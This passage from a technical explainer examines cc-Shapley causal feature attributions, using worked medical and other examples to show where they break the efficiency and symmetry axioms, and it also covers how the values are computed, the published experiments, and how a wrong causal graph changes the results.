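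The interventional shift differs from the total shift, E[Y | all features] − E[Y], which is how much a doctor's prediction changes after reading the patient's file. In the blood test, neither feature affects diabetes, so the interventional shift is 0 for every patient, even when the total shift is 0.8. The whole 7/15 comes from G's association terms, 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15 in the empty context and 1 − 1/5 = 4/5 after do(C = 0), each with weight 1/2.

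Each feature's cc-Shapley value likewise equals its do-Shapley value plus the weighted average of its A_j(S). Martin and Haufe describe their method as giving the scored "player" an advantage over the others, because only that player may use non-causal association. The weighted average is the size of that advantage.

The total shift also has a non-causal part, E[Y | all features] − E[Y | do(all features)], which comes from observing all the features jointly. The cc-Shapley credits instead measure each feature's association separately, with the features in its context set by intervention, so those features provide no evidence about their own causes. The separate amounts therefore need not add up to the joint one. Their sum is too small for the patient with C = 0 and G = 1, and too large when several features provide the same evidence.

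### Two positive tests and a probability above one

Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a disease and each patient takes two tests. Each test is positive for 90 per cent of the sick and negative for 90 per cent of the healthy, and the two tests make their errors independently. A patient tests positive on both.

One positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.692. Two raise it to 0.162/0.170 ≈ 0.953, so the total shift is 0.753. Now consider the first test in the context of the second. If someone sets the second result to positive, it has no bearing on whether the patient is sick, and the first test starts from 0.2 as if the second did not exist. Its contribution is 0.492 in both contexts, and so is its credit. The second test gets the same:

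| | Credit of each test | Sum of credits | Starting probability plus credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational Shapley value | 0.376 | 0.753 | 0.953 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0.492 | 0.985 | 1.185 |

Adding the credits to the prevalence, as people usually do with Shapley charts, gives a probability of 1.185. With ten such tests, all positive, the credits would sum to 4.92, though the total shift cannot exceed 0.8.

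The credits fail to add up here even though a value function exists. Each test contributes 0.492 whatever its context, so both orderings total 0.985 and the path condition holds. The value function is u(S) = 0.492 × the number of tests in S. Stern and Tettenhorst call such a game inessential, because every group gets exactly what its members would get separately. The credits satisfy efficiency for u, but u(both tests) isn't the change in any probability.

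For these two tests, cc-Shapley is the same as scoring one feature at a time. Martin and Haufe prove that a context doesn't change a feature's contribution if no feature in the context affects, directly or indirectly, either the scored feature or the target. In one of their examples, body mass index influences the risk of diabetes, and both influence two blood sugar measurements. Neither measurement affects body mass index or diabetes, so the cc-Shapley value of body mass index equals its one-feature score.

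The scores of individual features rarely add up to their joint score. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) study how much of the target's variance features explain across a population. They prove that the separate contributions of two groups of features sum to the joint contribution if the groups are independent and the best prediction is a sum of one function of each group. The two tests meet neither condition, because they depend on each other through the disease and a second positive result changes the probability by a different amount from the first. Each test alone explains 53 per cent of the variance in disease status, while both together explain 76 per cent.

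Credits can also add up correctly when the features don't act separately. König and colleagues give the example Y = X1 + X2 + √6 X1X2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance in Y, and the pair explains all of it, because the gain from the interaction and the loss from the overlap happen to cancel.

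Part of the overshoot comes from measuring evidence in probabilities. The odds of disease start at 1 to 4, and each positive test multiplies them by 9. Each test therefore adds log 9 ≈ 2.20 to the log-odds, and two tests add 4.39. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines the weight of a piece of evidence as this change in log-odds. The weight of two pieces together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) uses this property to add up scores for symptoms such as cough and fever, which must be independent among people with the same diagnosis. The two tests meet this condition, so their cc-Shapley credits would add up exactly to the total shift if computed in log-odds.

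Changing the scale does not restore efficiency in general, though. For the blood test patient with C = 1 and G = 1, the probability of diabetes stays at 1/5, so the total shift in log-odds is 0. Observing the high reading alone doubles the odds from 1/4 to 1/2, but observing it after do(C = 1) leaves them unchanged. G would therefore get 1/2 × log 2 ≈ 0.35 and C would get 0, so the credits would add up to about 0.35 instead of 0.

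### When the credits do add up

Efficiency returns if all the association terms vanish and the interventional shift equals the total shift. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) summarises the do-calculus as three rules for manipulating expressions that contain do. One rule covers when observing a variable is equivalent to setting it. By this rule, A_j(S) = 0 whenever S blocks every path between X_j and Y in the graph after deleting the arrows into S and the arrows out of X_j.

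With the arrows out of X_j gone, only back-door paths matter, i.e. paths that begin with an arrow into X_j. Setting a context can block such a path but cannot open one, so it is enough to check the empty context. An open back-door path exists in two situations:

- The target causes the feature, directly or through other variables.
- The feature and the target have a common cause, and this cause affects the target by some route that avoids the feature.

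If neither applies to any feature, the credits sum to the interventional shift. That shift then equals the total shift, because no feature is an effect of Y and the model has no hidden common causes.

The rule covers two independent causes of Y, which is why the XOR credits of 1/4 each added up to the total shift of 1/2. It also covers the chain X1 → X2 → Y, where the credits add up to the same total in either order. If X1 enters first, it gets E[Y | X1] − E[Y], and X2 gets the rest of the shift. If X2 enters first, it gets the whole shift, and X1 adds nothing because it affects Y only through X2.

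It would be natural to guess that efficiency fails only in anti-causal tasks, but a common cause among the features is enough:

| Graph | Total if X1 enters first | Total if X2 enters first |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → Y ← X2 | Total shift | Total shift |
| X1 → X2 → Y | Total shift | Total shift |
| X2 ← X1 → Y | Total shift | Total shift + E[Y \| X2] − E[Y] |

An example with bike rentals and hotels illustrates the last row. Suppose half of all days are summer days, averaging 300 rentals, and half are winter days, averaging 100. Hotels are busy on 80 per cent of summer days and 20 per cent of winter days, but they do not affect rentals. On a summer day with busy hotels, the expected number of rentals is 300, which is 100 above the overall average of 200.

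If the season enters first, it gets all 100 and the hotels get nothing. If the hotels enter first, observing that they are busy raises the expectation from 200 to 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100 = 260, so they get 60. The season's step then starts from E[Y | do(busy)] = 200 instead of 260, so the season gets 100 again. The credits total 100 in the first ordering and 160 in the second. Averaged over both orderings, the season gets 100 and the hotels get 30, which adds up to 130 for a shift of 100. Observational Shapley values would give 70 and 30. Cc-Shapley gives the hotels the same 30, but it doesn't deduct from the season's credit what the busy hotels already indicated about the season.

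This example also shows a gap in Martin and Haufe's lemma on when setting the context gives the same contribution as observing it. One version of the lemma requires that the target has no effect on the features and that no variable other than the scored feature, the context and the target is a common cause. The season and hotels meet this condition, since there are no other variables. Yet the season's contribution in the context of busy hotels is 300 − 200 = 100 when the hotels are set and 300 − 260 = 40 when they are observed. The lemma must also require that the scored feature is not a common cause of the context and the target.

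Causal graphs often contain a feature that causes both another feature and the outcome. For example, if exercise lowers the risk of diabetes partly through body weight and partly in other ways, it is a common cause of weight and diabetes. Observing someone's weight then also reveals something about their exercise, and the credits of the two features generally don't sum to the total shift.

Replacing the target with a model's output does not help either. Jung and colleagues note that setting all of a model's inputs fixes its output, so the interventional shift equals the total shift. But the association terms can remain. In the yes-or-no blood test, breakfast is a common cause of the reading and the best model's output. For the patient with C = 0 and G = 1, applying the formula to the output gives 1/5 to C and 7/15 to G, which add up to 2/3 instead of 0.8.

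The credits for a single case can also add up by coincidence. They did for the patient with a low reading in the yes-or-no blood test, even though the target causes the reading.

### Why rescaling cannot repair the sum

We can multiply all credits by a common factor so that they sum to the total shift, but this works poorly when the total shift is zero. For two positive tests, it works well, since a factor of 0.765 reduces each credit to 0.376, the observational value. The patient with C = 1 and G = 1 has credits of 0 and 1/15 and a total shift of 0, so the only possible factor is 0, which sets the reading's credit to 0.

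Conflicting evidence causes the same problem. If one of the two tests is positive and the other negative, they cancel and the probability stays at 0.2. The cc-Shapley credits are 0.492 and −0.173, which don't sum to zero. Multiplying both by zero would make them match the change in probability, but it would hide that one result points towards the disease and the other points away from it.

The rescaling factor can be negative. In the original breakfast example, the patient with a glucose reading of 140 and an intake of 100 has a total shift of −0.13, but the cc-Shapley credits are 0.17 for glucose and 0 for breakfast. Rescaling would give glucose −0.13, so a reading well above the healthy average would look like evidence against diabetes.

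Another option is to add the same amount to every credit. *FastSHAP* (2021), a method that trains a neural network to estimate Shapley values quickly, uses this correction to make its estimates satisfy efficiency. The correction is sound there because the true Shapley values have the sum that efficiency requires, so moving the estimates to the nearest set of credits with that sum cannot take them further from the true values. This justification does not apply to exact cc-Shapley values, because their true sum is different.

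The even split also undoes what cc-Shapley was meant to achieve. It subtracts 1/30 from each credit when C = 1 and G = 1, and adds 1/6 to each when C = 0 and G = 1. The breakfast's credits become −1/30 and 1/6, half of its misleading observational credits of −1/15 and 1/3.

With only these two features, no other correction works either. If the breakfast must get zero credit and the credits must sum to the total shift, the reading must get credit for the whole shift. The same high reading would then get a credit of 0.8 for a patient who skipped the large breakfast and zero for one who ate it.

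## What happens to symmetry and the null player

Cc-Shapley values also fail symmetry, the axiom that two features get equal credit if they add the same amount to every context that contains neither. This failure is different from the formula's more visible unequal treatment of features, in which one feature is observed and the others are set by intervention.

### Unequal roles do not imply unequal credit

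An observational term such as E[Y | C, G] is the same number whether C or G is being scored, but the corresponding cc-Shapley terms can differ. In the yes-or-no blood test, for a patient with a high reading and no large breakfast, the probability of diabetes is 1/5 if someone observes the breakfast and sets the reading, but 1 if someone observes the reading and sets the breakfast. Martin and Haufe write that their values therefore do not treat the features symmetrically, and they consider this asymmetry vital to the method.

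The roles inside a term do not show that the symmetry axiom fails, because every feature takes both roles in turn, under the same formula and weights. For instance, the two independent tests for one disease got 0.492 each. The axiom fails only if two features meet its condition but get different credits.

The condition normally compares v(S with i) with v(S with j). Cc-Shapley has no value function in general, so the condition has to refer to contributions instead: D_i(S) = D_j(S) for every context S that contains neither i nor j. If a value function does exist, the two versions are equivalent, and they imply something more. Because v(S with i) = v(S with j),

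v(S with i and j) − v(S with j) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i)

so the features also add the same in each other's presence. Shapley's weights depend only on the size of the context, and equal contributions in matching contexts then give equal credits.

Without a value function, two features can add the same amount to every context that contains neither of them and still add different amounts to contexts that contain the other. If they also add the same amount in those contexts, cc-Shapley gives them equal credit, so it keeps a weaker form of the symmetry axiom.

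Attribution rules more often lose symmetry through their weights. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) considers weighted averages of contributions that do come from a value function. In general these averages fail both efficiency and symmetry, and restoring symmetry requires weights that depend only on the size of the context. Cc-Shapley already has such weights, so choosing different weights of this kind would not restore symmetry in the example that follows.

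### A test result and its exact copy

Suppose a patient takes only one of the two tests from the previous section. The laboratory produces a result, X1, and software copies it without error into the patient's record as X2. The graph is Y → X1 → X2.

A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.2 to 0.692, a difference of D = 0.492. The increase is the same whether a doctor reads the result in the laboratory or in the record, so both features add D to the empty context. With only two features, the empty context is the only one that contains neither, so the features meet the condition of the symmetry axiom.

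The features differ only when someone sets one of them. If a clerk types "positive" into the record of a randomly chosen patient, the laboratory result is as informative as before and still adds D. If someone instead changes the laboratory result to "positive" before the software copies it, the record will be positive whether or not the patient is sick, so reading it adds nothing.

| State of the other feature | X1 adds | X2 adds |
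|---|---|---|
| Unknown | D | D |
| Observed | 0 | 0 |
| Set | D | 0 |

Each context has a weight of 1/2, so the credits for a patient with a positive result are:

| | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational Shapley value | D/2 = 0.246 | D/2 = 0.246 | D = 0.492 |
| cc-Shapley value | D = 0.492 | D/2 = 0.246 | 3D/2 = 0.738 |

This proves that the symmetry axiom fails.

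An exact copy is close to what the symmetry axiom is about, though it may look contrived. According to Frye and colleagues, when the context is observed, the axiom applies only if the two features carry identical information about the model's output, whatever else is known. Apart from features that carry no information at all, they expect this mostly when each feature determines the other.

The result does not depend on perfect copying either. If the software records the wrong value for 1 per cent of patients, the record adds 0.474 to the empty context and the laboratory result adds 0.492. The two features no longer meet the symmetry condition exactly, but observational Shapley values still give them nearly equal credits, 0.255 for the laboratory result and 0.237 for the record. Cc-Shapley gives them 0.492 and 0.237.

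### More copies, more credit

Now let the software send the laboratory result to several places, so that there are n features in all: the original and n − 1 copies, each made directly from X1. No copy affects X1 or the disease, so the original adds D to every context and gets D. A copy adds D if X1 is not yet in the context and nothing if it is. Each copy comes before X1 in half of all orderings, and so gets D/2. The total is

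D + (n − 1) × D/2 = D(n + 1)/2

The total shift is D, however many copies there are. With nine copies, the cc-Shapley credits sum to 5.5D, or about 2.71, while observational Shapley values divide D into ten equal parts of 0.049.

Both results are inconvenient for someone reading a chart. Observational credits make an informative measurement look unimportant if the dataset contains it ten times. Cc-Shapley does not change the original measurement's credit, but the total credit for a group of features, such as everything in the patient's record, grows with every duplicate column.

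The total also depends on how the copies were made. If each copy is made from the previous one, as in Y → X1 → X2 → X3, the last feature adds D only if it enters before both of the others. This happens in a third of all orderings, so X3 gets D/3. If the software had copied X3 directly from X1, X3 would get D/2, even though the data would be the same. With nine copies in a single chain, the credits are D, D/2, D/3 and so on down to D/10, which sum to about 1.44 instead of 2.71.

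### The same data with the arrows turned round

The position of the target matters as much as the order of copying. Suppose X1 is now the dose a nurse programs into a pump, X2 is the dose the pump delivers, and Y is a side effect. The pump always delivers what the nurse programmed, and the graph is X1 → X2 → Y. Let 26 per cent of patients get the high dose. Of these, 69.2 per cent have the side effect, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others.

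These numbers give the same joint distribution as the laboratory example. A high dose raises the probability of the side effect from 0.2 to 0.692, and each feature again adds D to the empty context. But this time neither adds anything once someone has set the other, so each gets D/2. What the nurse programmed no longer matters once the delivered dose is set. Setting the programmed dose also determines the delivered dose, so observing the delivered dose tells a doctor nothing new.

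A third arrangement makes X1 a common cause. If the programmed dose itself led to the side effect and the pump merely displayed it as X2, setting the display would leave the relation between X1 and Y intact. The credits would be unequal again:

| Graph, where X2 always equals X1 | cc-Shapley value of X1 | cc-Shapley value of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y → X1 → X2 | D | D/2 |
| X2 ← X1 → Y | D | D/2 |
| X1 → X2 → Y | D/2 | D/2 |

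X1 gets the full D when a path connects it to the target without passing through X2. Unequal credit can therefore also occur outside anti-causal tasks, and two features can get equal credit even when one causes the other.

No method that uses only the data could reproduce this table, because all three rows have the same data. Similarly, Raskutti and colleagues point out that if two features are always equal, the target could depend on the first, the second or their average, and the predictions would be the same in every case that occurs. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has to choose between such features arbitrarily, so its importance scores depend partly on how the programmer implemented that choice.

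Cc-Shapley breaks the tie with the causal graph, which works well if the graph describes something real. It works less well if a dataset contains one measured temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The causal model allows no hidden common cause, so the graph needs an arrow between the two columns to keep them consistent, but no fact determines its direction. If the temperature is a symptom of the disease, the person who draws the graph decides which column gets twice the credit of the other. Removing duplicate columns first seems better than interpreting the difference.

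### Four readings of "adds nothing"

The null player axiom requires zero credit for a feature that adds nothing to any context. People have interpreted "adds nothing" in several ways for prediction problems, and cc-Shapley satisfies the axiom under only some of these interpretations.

The null player axiom, stated with contributions in place of a value function, requires a feature to receive zero attribution if it adds nothing in any context. Every weighted average of contributions satisfies this axiom, because if D_j(S) = 0 for every context S, the average is also zero. Cc-Shapley and observational Shapley values therefore both satisfy it, each with respect to its own contributions.

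A feature that gets no credit can still be informative, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the original breakfast example, take a patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates and has a glucose reading of 133.4. On its own, the reading raises the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.30. If someone has set the breakfast to 100 grams, the same reading lowers the probability from 0.15 to almost zero. The contributions of about 0.15 and −0.15 cancel, so the reading gets no credit although it is informative in both contexts.

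**The feature is unrelated to the target.** cc-Shapley gives zero to any feature without an open path to Y, as the proof of the statistical association property showed. It can still give credit to features that are independent of Y but have an open path to it, such as the inputs of an exclusive-or. Observational Shapley values can give credit even to a feature without an open path. In the yes-or-no blood test, they give a credit of 1/3 to the absence of a large breakfast.

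**The feature has no effect on the target.** Under this definition of a null player, cc-Shapley does not satisfy the null player axiom, by design. Changing a laboratory result does not change whether the patient has the disease, yet cc-Shapley gives the result 0.492. In a purely anti-causal task, a method that satisfied this version of the axiom would have to give zero to every symptom and test result.

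A feature that has no effect on the target can also get credit when other features do cause the target. Jung and colleagues return to the example of two features that are always equal, this time because of a hidden common cause, and let only one of them affect the outcome. The other feature still gets an observational Shapley value of 1/4. The cc-Shapley formula also gives it 1/4, because its contribution to the empty context is the same, and setting the feature that matters fixes the outcome, so the other feature adds nothing after that.

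This reading is stricter than the previous one. A chain of arrows from a feature to the target is an open path when nothing else is observed, so a feature with no open path to the target cannot affect it. Any method that gives zero to every feature without an effect therefore also gives zero to the breakfast.

Under Sundararajan and Najmi's Dummy requirement, a feature should get zero if changing it never changes the trained model's output. Cc-Shapley fails this requirement because it scores features using the target rather than the model's output. In the laboratory example, the patient's record gets 0.246 even if the model uses only X1, the same score it would get if the model used the record.

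Replacing the target with the model's output, which Martin and Haufe allow, would not fix this case. Finding a positive entry in the record still raises the expected output from 0.2 to 0.692, because it shows that the laboratory result is positive. The entry therefore still adds D when the context is empty, and its attribution is still D/2. The failure comes from both observing the scored feature and scoring Y.

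Observational Shapley values fail for the same reasons. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of a model that returns the square of a feature B and ignores a feature A. In nearly all cases, A is 1 and B is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, both features are 5 and the output is 25. Observing either feature at 5 identifies this case, so observational Shapley values divide the 22.5 difference from the average equally between the features, and A gets 11.25 even though the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, in a fairness audit, such attributions could make a model appear to depend on a sensitive feature that its developer had deliberately left out.

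They prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces the features outside S with the values of a fixed comparison input. Replacing a feature the model doesn't use never changes the output, so that feature always gets zero credit.

Another possible rule gives zero to any feature that adds nothing once all the others are known, but exact copies show that it divides credit poorly. The laboratory result is redundant if the doctor has the record, and vice versa, so both would get zero although together they contain all the evidence. Raskutti and colleagues discuss a method of this kind, MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest contribution over all contexts instead of the average. It is useful for choosing which single column to drop from a dataset, but not for explaining a prediction.

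### Linearity

Linearity still holds, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values after any combination of observing and setting features. Suppose a hospital expects to spend 1,000 euros on each case of one disease and 500 on each case of another. A feature's credit for the total expected cost is then 1,000 times its credit for the first disease plus 500 times its credit for the second.

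This requires a single causal model that contains both diseases, and the same features must be scored throughout. Linearity does not cover changes to the graph. In the copy example, reversing the arrows halved X1's credit without changing the data or the target.

Linearity requires the set of features to stay the same for observational values too. Sundararajan and Najmi report a failure of linearity for their rare case, where one model outputs the square of B and another outputs A. If each model has only the feature it uses, B gets 22.5 from the first and nothing from the second, but 13.25 from a third model that has both features and adds the two outputs. If all three models have both features, B gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25.

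The following table compares the two methods when both score the target Y:

| Requirement | cc-Shapley | Observational Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: credits sum to the total shift | Fails in general | Holds |
| Symmetry: equal contributions to every context containing neither feature give equal credit | Fails | Holds |
| Null player: zero in every term gives zero credit | Holds | Holds |
| Zero credit without an open path to the target | Holds | Fails |
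| Zero credit without an effect on the target | Fails | Fails |
| Zero credit if the trained model ignores the feature | Fails | Fails |
| Linearity, for a fixed set of features | Holds for a fixed causal model | Holds |

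## Computing the values and testing them

The cc-Shapley values so far came from small causal models with known equations. With real data, nobody has set the features, so a term such as E[Y | X_j, do(S)] has to be simulated or computed from a formula that uses only observed quantities. Martin and Haufe provide both methods, and both require a causal graph.

### Simulating the intervention

Their algorithm takes a structural causal model, a feature X_j and a context S:

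1. Choose a distribution q for the features in S. Martin and Haufe use the joint distribution that these features have in the original model.
2. Replace the equations of the features in S with random draws from q, which deletes every arrow into S.
3. Simulate many cases from the altered model.
4. Train one model on these cases to predict Y from S, and another to predict Y from S and X_j.
5. Enter the values of the case at hand in both models and subtract the prediction that uses only S from the one that also uses X_j.

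The models in step 4 are ordinary predictive models, which learn only from observation. They still give interventional expectations because the draws from q assign the context at random, much as a clinical trial assigns a treatment. No arrows enter S in the altered model, so observing S there is equivalent to setting it.

In the yes-or-no blood test, 60 per cent of patients have a high reading. If S contains only the reading G, the algorithm gives a high reading to a random 60 out of every 100 simulated patients. Of these 60, 12 have diabetes, which is 1/5. Thirty of the 60 ate no large breakfast, and 6 of those 30 have diabetes, which is also 1/5. Knowing that a patient with a high reading ate no large breakfast therefore doesn't change the probability of diabetes. In the original data, it raises that probability from 1/3 to 1.

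The choice of q matters little, as long as q covers the values of interest. Once someone has set S to particular values, how often S usually takes those values doesn't affect the other variables. Martin and Haufe also tried drawing each context feature independently and got practically the same results.

Each trained model is a function of its inputs, so the same pair of models can be used for every patient. But training can require a lot of simulated data. For the original breakfast example, which has only two features, Martin and Haufe trained the models on three million cases with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds predictive models from decision trees.

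With real data, the equations are unknown too. Given a causal graph and an assumption about how noise enters the equations, one can estimate each variable's equation by training a model to predict that variable from its direct causes. Any error in the estimated equations carries over into the simulated populations.

### How many models this takes

Each of n features has 2^(n−1) possible contexts, and each combination of a feature and a context needs its own model of E[Y | X_j, do(S)]. The other expectation, E[Y | do(S)], is the same for every scored feature, so it needs only one model per context. There are 2^n − 1 contexts, because every set except the full one can be a context. The total is

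n × 2^(n−1) + 2^n − 1

This count includes the empty context, for which the "model" is simply the average of Y. Observational Shapley values need one model for each of the 2^n sets:

| Number of features | Models for cc-Shapley values | Models for observational Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 19 | 8 |
| 8 | 1,279 | 256 |
| 20 | 11,534,335 | 1,048,576 |

Both counts soon become impractical, so most software estimates Shapley values from a sample of contexts. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, list several such estimators, including permutation sampling and a regression method called KernelSHAP. They all evaluate v(S) for a limited number of sets. Cc-Shapley generally has no value function to evaluate, and how much this matters depends on the estimator.

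Permutation sampling needs only a small change to work for cc-Shapley. It draws random orderings of the features and averages what each feature adds when it enters. With a value function, an ordering of n features requires only n + 1 numbers, because the value after one feature enters is also the value before the next one does. In cc-Shapley these two values can differ, so each ordering requires 2n numbers. The average still approaches the correct value, but each ordering takes up to twice as much computation.

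KernelSHAP is harder to adapt because it fits a weighted linear model to the values v(S) and uses the coefficients as credits. Without a value function, the model has no single number to fit for each set S.

Methods for do-Shapley values, which intervene on every feature, save work by treating contexts as equivalent if setting them has the same effect on the target. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) reuses stored results for equivalent contexts, and Witter and colleagues turn the idea into an exact algorithm. Martin and Haufe mention both as possible ways to handle larger problems but did not test them.

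The blood test example shows why this shortcut would give wrong cc-Shapley values. Preventing a large breakfast doesn't change the probability of diabetes, so the shortcut would treat the empty context and do(C = 0) as equivalent. But a high reading adds 2/15 in the empty context and 4/5 after do(C = 0). A cc-Shapley value is the do-Shapley value plus an average of association terms, so the fast methods could still compute the do-Shapley value, and only the association terms would need separate estimation.

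### Shortcuts that avoid simulation

Martin and Haufe prove three results that make it possible to train some of the models directly on the data. The simplest, from the section on efficiency, is that the one-feature score is enough if the context affects neither X_j nor Y.

Observing the context gives the same contribution as setting it if there is no open back-door path from S to X_j or to Y. The breakfast meets this condition as a context for the reading, because no arrow enters it.

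Martin and Haufe also give an alternative condition for purely causal tasks, the one that failed for the season and the busy hotels. The proof in their preprint treats the two expectations in a contribution separately. The equation E[Y | X_j, do(S)] = E[Y | X_j, S] is correct because observing X_j blocks the fork S ← X_j → Y. But X_j is not observed in the baseline, E[Y | do(S)], so the fork stays open. The condition does not rule this out, because it excludes only common causes other than X_j. For the hotels, the data therefore give the first expectation correctly but not the baseline.

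The remaining result adapts Pearl's back-door adjustment, which replaces an intervention with a suitably weighted average of observations. It requires a set W of other features that meets two conditions:

- The features in S do not affect X_j or any feature in W.
- W blocks every back-door path from S to Y, both by itself and together with X_j.

The contribution is then

D_j(S) = the sum over w of P(w | X_j) × E[Y | X_j, S, w] − the sum over w of P(w) × E[Y | S, w]

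where w runs over the possible values of W.

For example, suppose that exercise lowers both body weight and the risk of diabetes, and people who exercise are more likely to belong to a gym. We want to know what gym membership adds when the context is a high body weight. Exercise is the common cause of weight and diabetes, so it serves as W. Half the population exercises, and 80 per cent of gym members do. Among heavy people, 10 per cent of those who exercise and 30 per cent of those who don't have diabetes, whether or not they belong to a gym.

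If someone could make everyone heavy, the average risk would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20. Among gym members it would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, so membership adds −0.06. The first calculation uses the share of the whole population that exercises, not the share of heavy people who exercise, which would be lower because exercise reduces weight.

The formula requires P(W | X_j), which is hard to estimate when W contains many features. The formula also does not apply if the context affects the scored feature. Martin and Haufe found it more practical to estimate the equations and simulate.

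### Three experiments

Apart from the breakfast example, Martin and Haufe tested their method on random linear models, an invented diabetes dataset and measurements of proteins.

For the linear test, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 causal models, each with a target and eight features. They put the nine variables in random order, drew an arrow from each variable to each later one with a probability of 80 per cent, and gave every arrow a random strength. They then generated 30,000 cases from each model. The noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. The direction of the arrows can be determined from linear data when the noise is not normal, so they could use an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to recover the graph from the data alone.

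In each model, the researchers compared three slopes for predicting Y from X1: with X1 alone, with X2 observed as context, and with X2 set by intervention. They also calculated how much X2 acted as a collider on the paths between X1 and Y. Where X2 acted almost entirely as a collider, observing it usually moved the slope far from its value with X1 alone, while setting it left the slope unchanged.

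This result agrees with the theory, so the experiment mainly tests the estimation, including the recovery of the graph. The conditions were about as favourable as possible, since the equations were linear, the noise had the right form and there were no hidden common causes. The experiment also tests only one contribution at a time, not complete cc-Shapley values.

The diabetes experiment uses the earlier example, in which a higher body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and BMI and diabetes both affect two blood measurements, current glucose and average blood sugar. Average blood sugar also affects current glucose. In the equations that Martin and Haufe chose, the risk of diabetes is 12 per cent at a BMI of 25 and 27 per cent at a BMI of 35.

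Observational Shapley values still gave high BMI negative credit. BMI raises the blood measurements directly, so it acts as a suppressor, just as the breakfast did. The misleading credit is worse here because BMI does raise the risk. With cc-Shapley, the credit of a high BMI became positive. Whatever the blood measurements are, it equals BMI's one-feature score, which is about 0.14 for a BMI of 35 (0.27 minus the population average of 0.13).

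Three features normally require 19 models, but the shortcuts reduce the work in this example. BMI has no causes in the graph, so one can observe it instead of setting it, and setting current glucose changes no other variable. This leaves eight different expectations, including the plain average of Y. Only two need a simulation, both for scoring current glucose after setting average blood sugar.

The protein experiment uses single-cell measurements that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. Martin and Haufe kept eight of the eleven proteins, leaving out three that the original study linked to the others with low confidence. They used a version of the data with three concentration levels, coded 0, 1 and 2, and took the protein PKA as the target. That leaves seven features, for which the formula gives 575 models.

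The researchers trained a classifier to predict each protein from its direct causes in a published graph, and combined the classifiers into a causal model. A high level of the protein PKC got slightly positive credit when scored on its own, but its observational Shapley values were mixed or negative. These values were also negative for several cells with a high level of P38. Colliders lie between these two proteins and PKA in the graph. The cc-Shapley values were closer to the one-feature scores and kept PKC's slightly positive credit. For Jnk, all the methods gave similar results.

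Martin and Haufe fitted a model with the published graph, then used that model both to simulate all the cells in this test and to carry out the interventions. The test therefore could not have exposed an error in the graph. The dataset includes cells in which experimenters intervened on a protein, so a more direct test would be to hold back some of those experiments and check whether the fitted model predicts their results.

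Martin and Haufe plot the results of all three experiments but give no summary statistic, such as the share of cases in which the credit changed sign. The plots show the direction of the change, but it is hard to say from them how common or how large it is. The comparison with one-feature scores is also an imperfect test, because such scores can miss a feature that matters, as XOR shows.

A better benchmark is easier to find for methods that measure causal effects. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) introduce a fast method that follows a model's output along the arrows of a causal graph. They used artificial data with known equations to calculate how much setting each feature would change the model's output, then checked how closely each attribution method's ranking of the features matched the ranking by these effects. This comparison wouldn't suit cc-Shapley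 values of the target, which are designed to give credit to symptoms.

### What happens if the graph is wrong

The yes-or-no blood test is small enough to try several wrong graphs by hand. The table gives the credits for the patient with a high reading and no large breakfast. In each row, the analyst estimates the equations from the same data but assumes a different graph, and T is an unmeasured trait:

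| Assumed graph | Can it fit the data? | Credit of breakfast C | Credit of reading G |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → G ← Y (correct) | Yes | 0 | 7/15 |
| C → G ← Y, plus C → Y | Yes | 0 | 7/15 |
| Y → G, with C unconnected | No | 0 | 2/15 |
| Y → G → C, plus Y → C | Yes | 2/5 | 2/15 |
| C ← T → G ← Y | Yes | 0 | 2/15 |

The unnecessary arrow C → Y is harmless because breakfast and diabetes are independent in the data and the estimated equation gives the arrow no weight. A missing arrow is more serious because no amount of data can correct the omission.

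Reversing the arrow between breakfast and reading gives the worst result. The reading then influences the breakfast, so setting the reading does not break the link between them. The data contain no healthy patient with a high reading and no large breakfast. Once the reading is set to high in the simulation, the absence of a large breakfast therefore implies diabetes. The breakfast gets a credit of 2/5, more than the misleading 1/3 from observational Shapley values.

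Anyone who knows that breakfast came before the blood test can reject this graph. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness could also reject it, because the graph has an arrow from diabetes to breakfast although the two are independent. Two independent variables that become dependent when a third is observed are the typical sign of a collider, so the data can sometimes reveal the structure that cc-Shapley is meant to handle.

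Chains and forks are harder to tell apart. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) notes that data alone generally identify only a class of graphs that imply the same independences. One such class contains X1 → X2 → X3, the same chain with both arrows reversed, and the fork X1 ← X2 → X3. The laboratory result and its imperfect record, where the software makes a mistake for 1 per cent of patients, belong to a class of this kind. For a patient with two positive entries, the credits are:

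| Graph | Credit of laboratory result | Credit of record |
|---|---|---|
| Disease → laboratory result → record | 0.492 | 0.237 |
| Disease ← laboratory result → record | 0.492 | 0.237 |
| Record → laboratory result → disease | 0.255 | 0.237 |

The data determine the record's credit but allow two values for the laboratory result's credit. If the copy is exact, the graph Y → X2 → X1 fits the data as well as Y → X1 → X2, so the data do not show which feature is in the middle. Switching from one graph to the other swaps the two features' credits.

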